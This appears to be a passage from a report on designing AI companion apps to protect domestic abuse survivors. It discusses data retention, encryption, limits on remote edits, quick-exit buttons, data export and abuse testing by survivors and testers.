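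Similar work on smart homes includes a doctoral project by Kieron Turk, one of the designers of the HARMS checklist. UKRI's *Investigating the impact of technology on domestic abuse* describes the plan to create a system that would let victims regain access to their devices, revoke an abuser's access and see invasions of their privacy. This description is not evidence that such a system protects people.

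### Short retention and real deletion

A service that erases chats after 30 days limits what anyone who gains access later can read. *Self-Expansion Through AI* reports an average of 5.5 hours a week spent talking to a companion. At that rate, a complete archive would hold about 450 hours of conversation after 19 months, while a 30-day archive would hold about 24. Erasing chats would also limit what a hacker or a company that buys the service could read, but it would do little against a partner who reads the chats every evening.

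Deletion has to cover more than the visible conversation. If a woman deletes a chat about moving to a refuge, the companion may still have "plans to leave in March" in its memory. Copies may also remain in backups, with the model supplier or in data set aside for training. An auditor could test this by telling a companion an invented fact, deleting the chat, and then looking for the fact in the memory, the data export and the companion's later replies. The auditor would need to inspect backups and suppliers' copies separately. A court could still order the service to keep what users delete, as happened with ChatGPT.

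An abuser who finds an empty chat might ask the user why. It would be safer for the service to delete everyone's chats after a short time by default, because an empty archive would then not suggest that she had something to hide. The abuser could still switch the setting off or photograph the screen.

Short retention also has drawbacks for users. A survivor may need the chats as evidence, and someone attached to a companion may treasure them. The service could keep the edit history longer than the conversations, since it can show who changed the companion without preserving everything the survivor said. She could also save selected messages, ideally somewhere her partner cannot reach.

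### Encryption that keeps the operator out

"Encrypted" can describe very different arrangements. What matters is who holds the key and where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who can read the chats, apart from someone with the user's unlocked phone |
|---|---|
| Encryption only on the way to the operator | The operator, and anyone who copies its database |
| The operator encrypts stored chats and keeps the key | The operator, and anyone who obtains the key |
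| Only the user's device holds the key to stored chats | The operator's or supplier's systems while they produce a reply |
| The model and chats stay on the user's device | Nobody |

A language model normally needs readable text to produce a reply, so an operator that runs the model on its own servers could copy the conversation at that point, even if it cannot open the stored version later. Running the model on the phone removes that opportunity, but phones can run only fairly small models, and the user still has to trust that the app sends nothing out.

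Encrypting chats with a key that only the user holds makes the companion's memory harder to provide. The operator's servers could no longer search years of chats for a relevant fact, so the user's phone would have to find it and send it with her message. If she lost her only key, she would lose the companion's history. A recovery contact would let her restore it, but she might choose her husband, who could be the person the encryption is meant to keep out.

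The operator also could not search old conversations for a pattern of abuse, which would weaken its safety checks. Investigators would need the user to unlock the records before they could check whether someone had altered a companion.

Encryption is most useful against curious employees, hackers and buyers of the archive. It does not stop an operator from steering a user, because the operator can still add hidden instructions before the model replies. It also does not stop a partner who knows the phone's passcode or can make the user reveal it.

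### Limits on remote changes

A partner should not be able to change a user's companion from his own phone without her knowledge. The service could hold any change made on another device, and keep the old version running, until she approves it in the chat. Similarly, a creator's revision to a published character could reach existing users only after they accept it. For changes by the operator, the service could publish each new system prompt and have an outside auditor check that individual users do not receive a different one.

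Remote control of a connected medical device can seriously harm someone who depends on it. Straw and colleagues cite publicly recorded cases of abusers assaulting partners through remotely connected insulin pumps, and note that a patient may be unable to disconnect a device without losing an essential function. A user who relies on an AI companion for comfort may likewise be reluctant to switch it off, although it does not keep them alive. In a simulated investigation, forensic practitioners routinely overlooked the medical devices, and police could easily overlook a companion.

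A waiting period might deter some abusers. Bellini combined seven studies involving 152 abusive partners, most of them in programmes meant to change their behaviour. Many said they had acted on impulse or to protect the other person, and many described ways they resisted the urge to repeat the abuse. People in such programmes have reasons to present themselves well, so their explanations may be unreliable. But if some of the abuse is impulsive, a day's delay could prevent a hostile edit. Hutchings similarly argues that secret monitoring should be hard and that technology companies should be more willing to inconvenience users.

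A patient abuser would simply wait. He could also pick up her phone and approve the change himself, or tell her to approve it.

### Quick-exit buttons

Many support websites have a button that lets a visitor leave quickly if someone walks in. Turk and Hutchings's *Click Here to Exit* (2023) examined exit mechanisms on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites, and Hutchings, looking back in 2026, called such buttons "often little more than a placebo". They typically replaced the page with another website, and only some also removed the original page from the browser's history. Two common faults were that cookie notices covered the button and that it disappeared when the visitor scrolled down.

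In July 2023, the British government's design team introduced a more careful design, a shared exit button that built on work by the Ministry of Justice. According to *Exit this page*, the team's guidance for people who build public services, the button immediately covers the screen while a neutral page loads, by default BBC Weather. Visitors can also trigger it by pressing the shift key three times within five seconds. The team based the design on research with people who had experienced domestic abuse and people with accessibility needs.

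*Exit this page fast with the Design System's new component* (2023) reports that research showed the team needed to explain more clearly how the exit button affects browsing history and information a user has entered. The research also led to changes for people who use assistive technology. This is good evidence that testing improved the design, but it does not show how often the button protects someone from discovery.

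Public bodies still describe quick exit buttons inconsistently. *Quick Exit Button*, from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), warns that someone can press the back button to see the page the user left. Western Australia's Corruption and Crime Commission suggests its button is useful for leaving "without leaving traces in your browser history", but then states that the button does not clear the history. The NSW Government tells designers that a false sense of safety is itself harmful.

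Snyder's *Request "Off the Record"* describes a feature of the Brave browser that lets a sensitive website ask the browser not to record a visit. The user decides whether to accept. The browser still records visits to other sites, so the history has no large gap that might arouse suspicion. The feature cannot hide the visit from spyware, browser extensions or someone monitoring the network.

A companion app could include a quick-exit button for hiding the screen when a partner enters the room. But the app and its chats would still be on the phone, so the button would not help if the partner picked up the phone.

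### Leaving with one's data

A user who wants to leave for good may hesitate because she would lose a companion she has talked to for years. An export of the character description, memories and chats could let her recreate the companion on an account her partner does not control. The recreated companion might not feel the same, particularly if the new service uses a different model.

When a hostile partner pays for the account, the service should let the user send her exported data to a new address without notifying the partner, and should leave no copy in the phone's downloads. She might also want the old account to stay open for a while, because her partner could notice if it suddenly disappeared.

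If exporting data is easy, an abuser who has a woman's login could copy everything in her account within minutes. The service could require her personal password even on an unlocked phone, wait a day before preparing the file, and record the request in the access history. Google's log of recent security activity already includes requests to download an account's data. A delay would frustrate a woman who has to leave the same night, so the service could let her download a small file immediately, containing only the character and the memories she selects.

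### Who does the work, and whether products change

Survivors currently do much of the work of securing their accounts and devices themselves. In its guide to unauthorised account access, Chayn lists 12 protective steps, from changing recovery details to resetting a device, and acknowledges that they can be exhausting. Volunteers and researchers do much of the remaining work. By 2023, the New York clinic that Daffalla and colleagues studied had more than 30 consultants and had handled over 400 referrals.

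Safety by design moves more of this work to the company. Its staff describe the product, list who might misuse it and how, decide which threats matter most and design defences, ideally before release. Hutchings wants them to assume that the account administrator may be hostile and that some users may be under duress. They would also have to design for a household whose members may have conflicting interests, rather than for a single user.

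Abuse testing of a companion could give one tester the payer's account, another the user's phone, and a third, playing a former partner, an old login. The team would record whether each could read a chat, plant a false memory or lock the user out, and how long the user took to notice. The testers would repeat the attempts after each design change. In a further round, the person playing the user would have to hand over her password when asked, because a defence that works only if the user can refuse will fail many of the people who need it.

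Survivors can identify problems that engineers miss, such as an alert that looks helpful but would start an argument at home. The company should pay them, work through a support organisation and let them comment on a mock-up without describing their own abuse. People who have left an abuser are safer to recruit, but they may judge risks differently from those who still live with one. Support workers could help represent people who cannot safely take part.

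There is some evidence that such work changes products. The British government changed its exit button because of user research, and makers of location trackers improved their protections after outside researchers and journalists exposed flaws in them. But telling companies about a flaw may not be enough. Daffalla and colleagues reported weaknesses in login histories to Google, Apple, Facebook and WhatsApp, and the last three met with them to discuss possible fixes. When Bhattacharya and colleagues later tested 100 websites, one of Facebook's login histories stayed empty after five logins. No site met all six of their design principles, which include complete records and clear wording.
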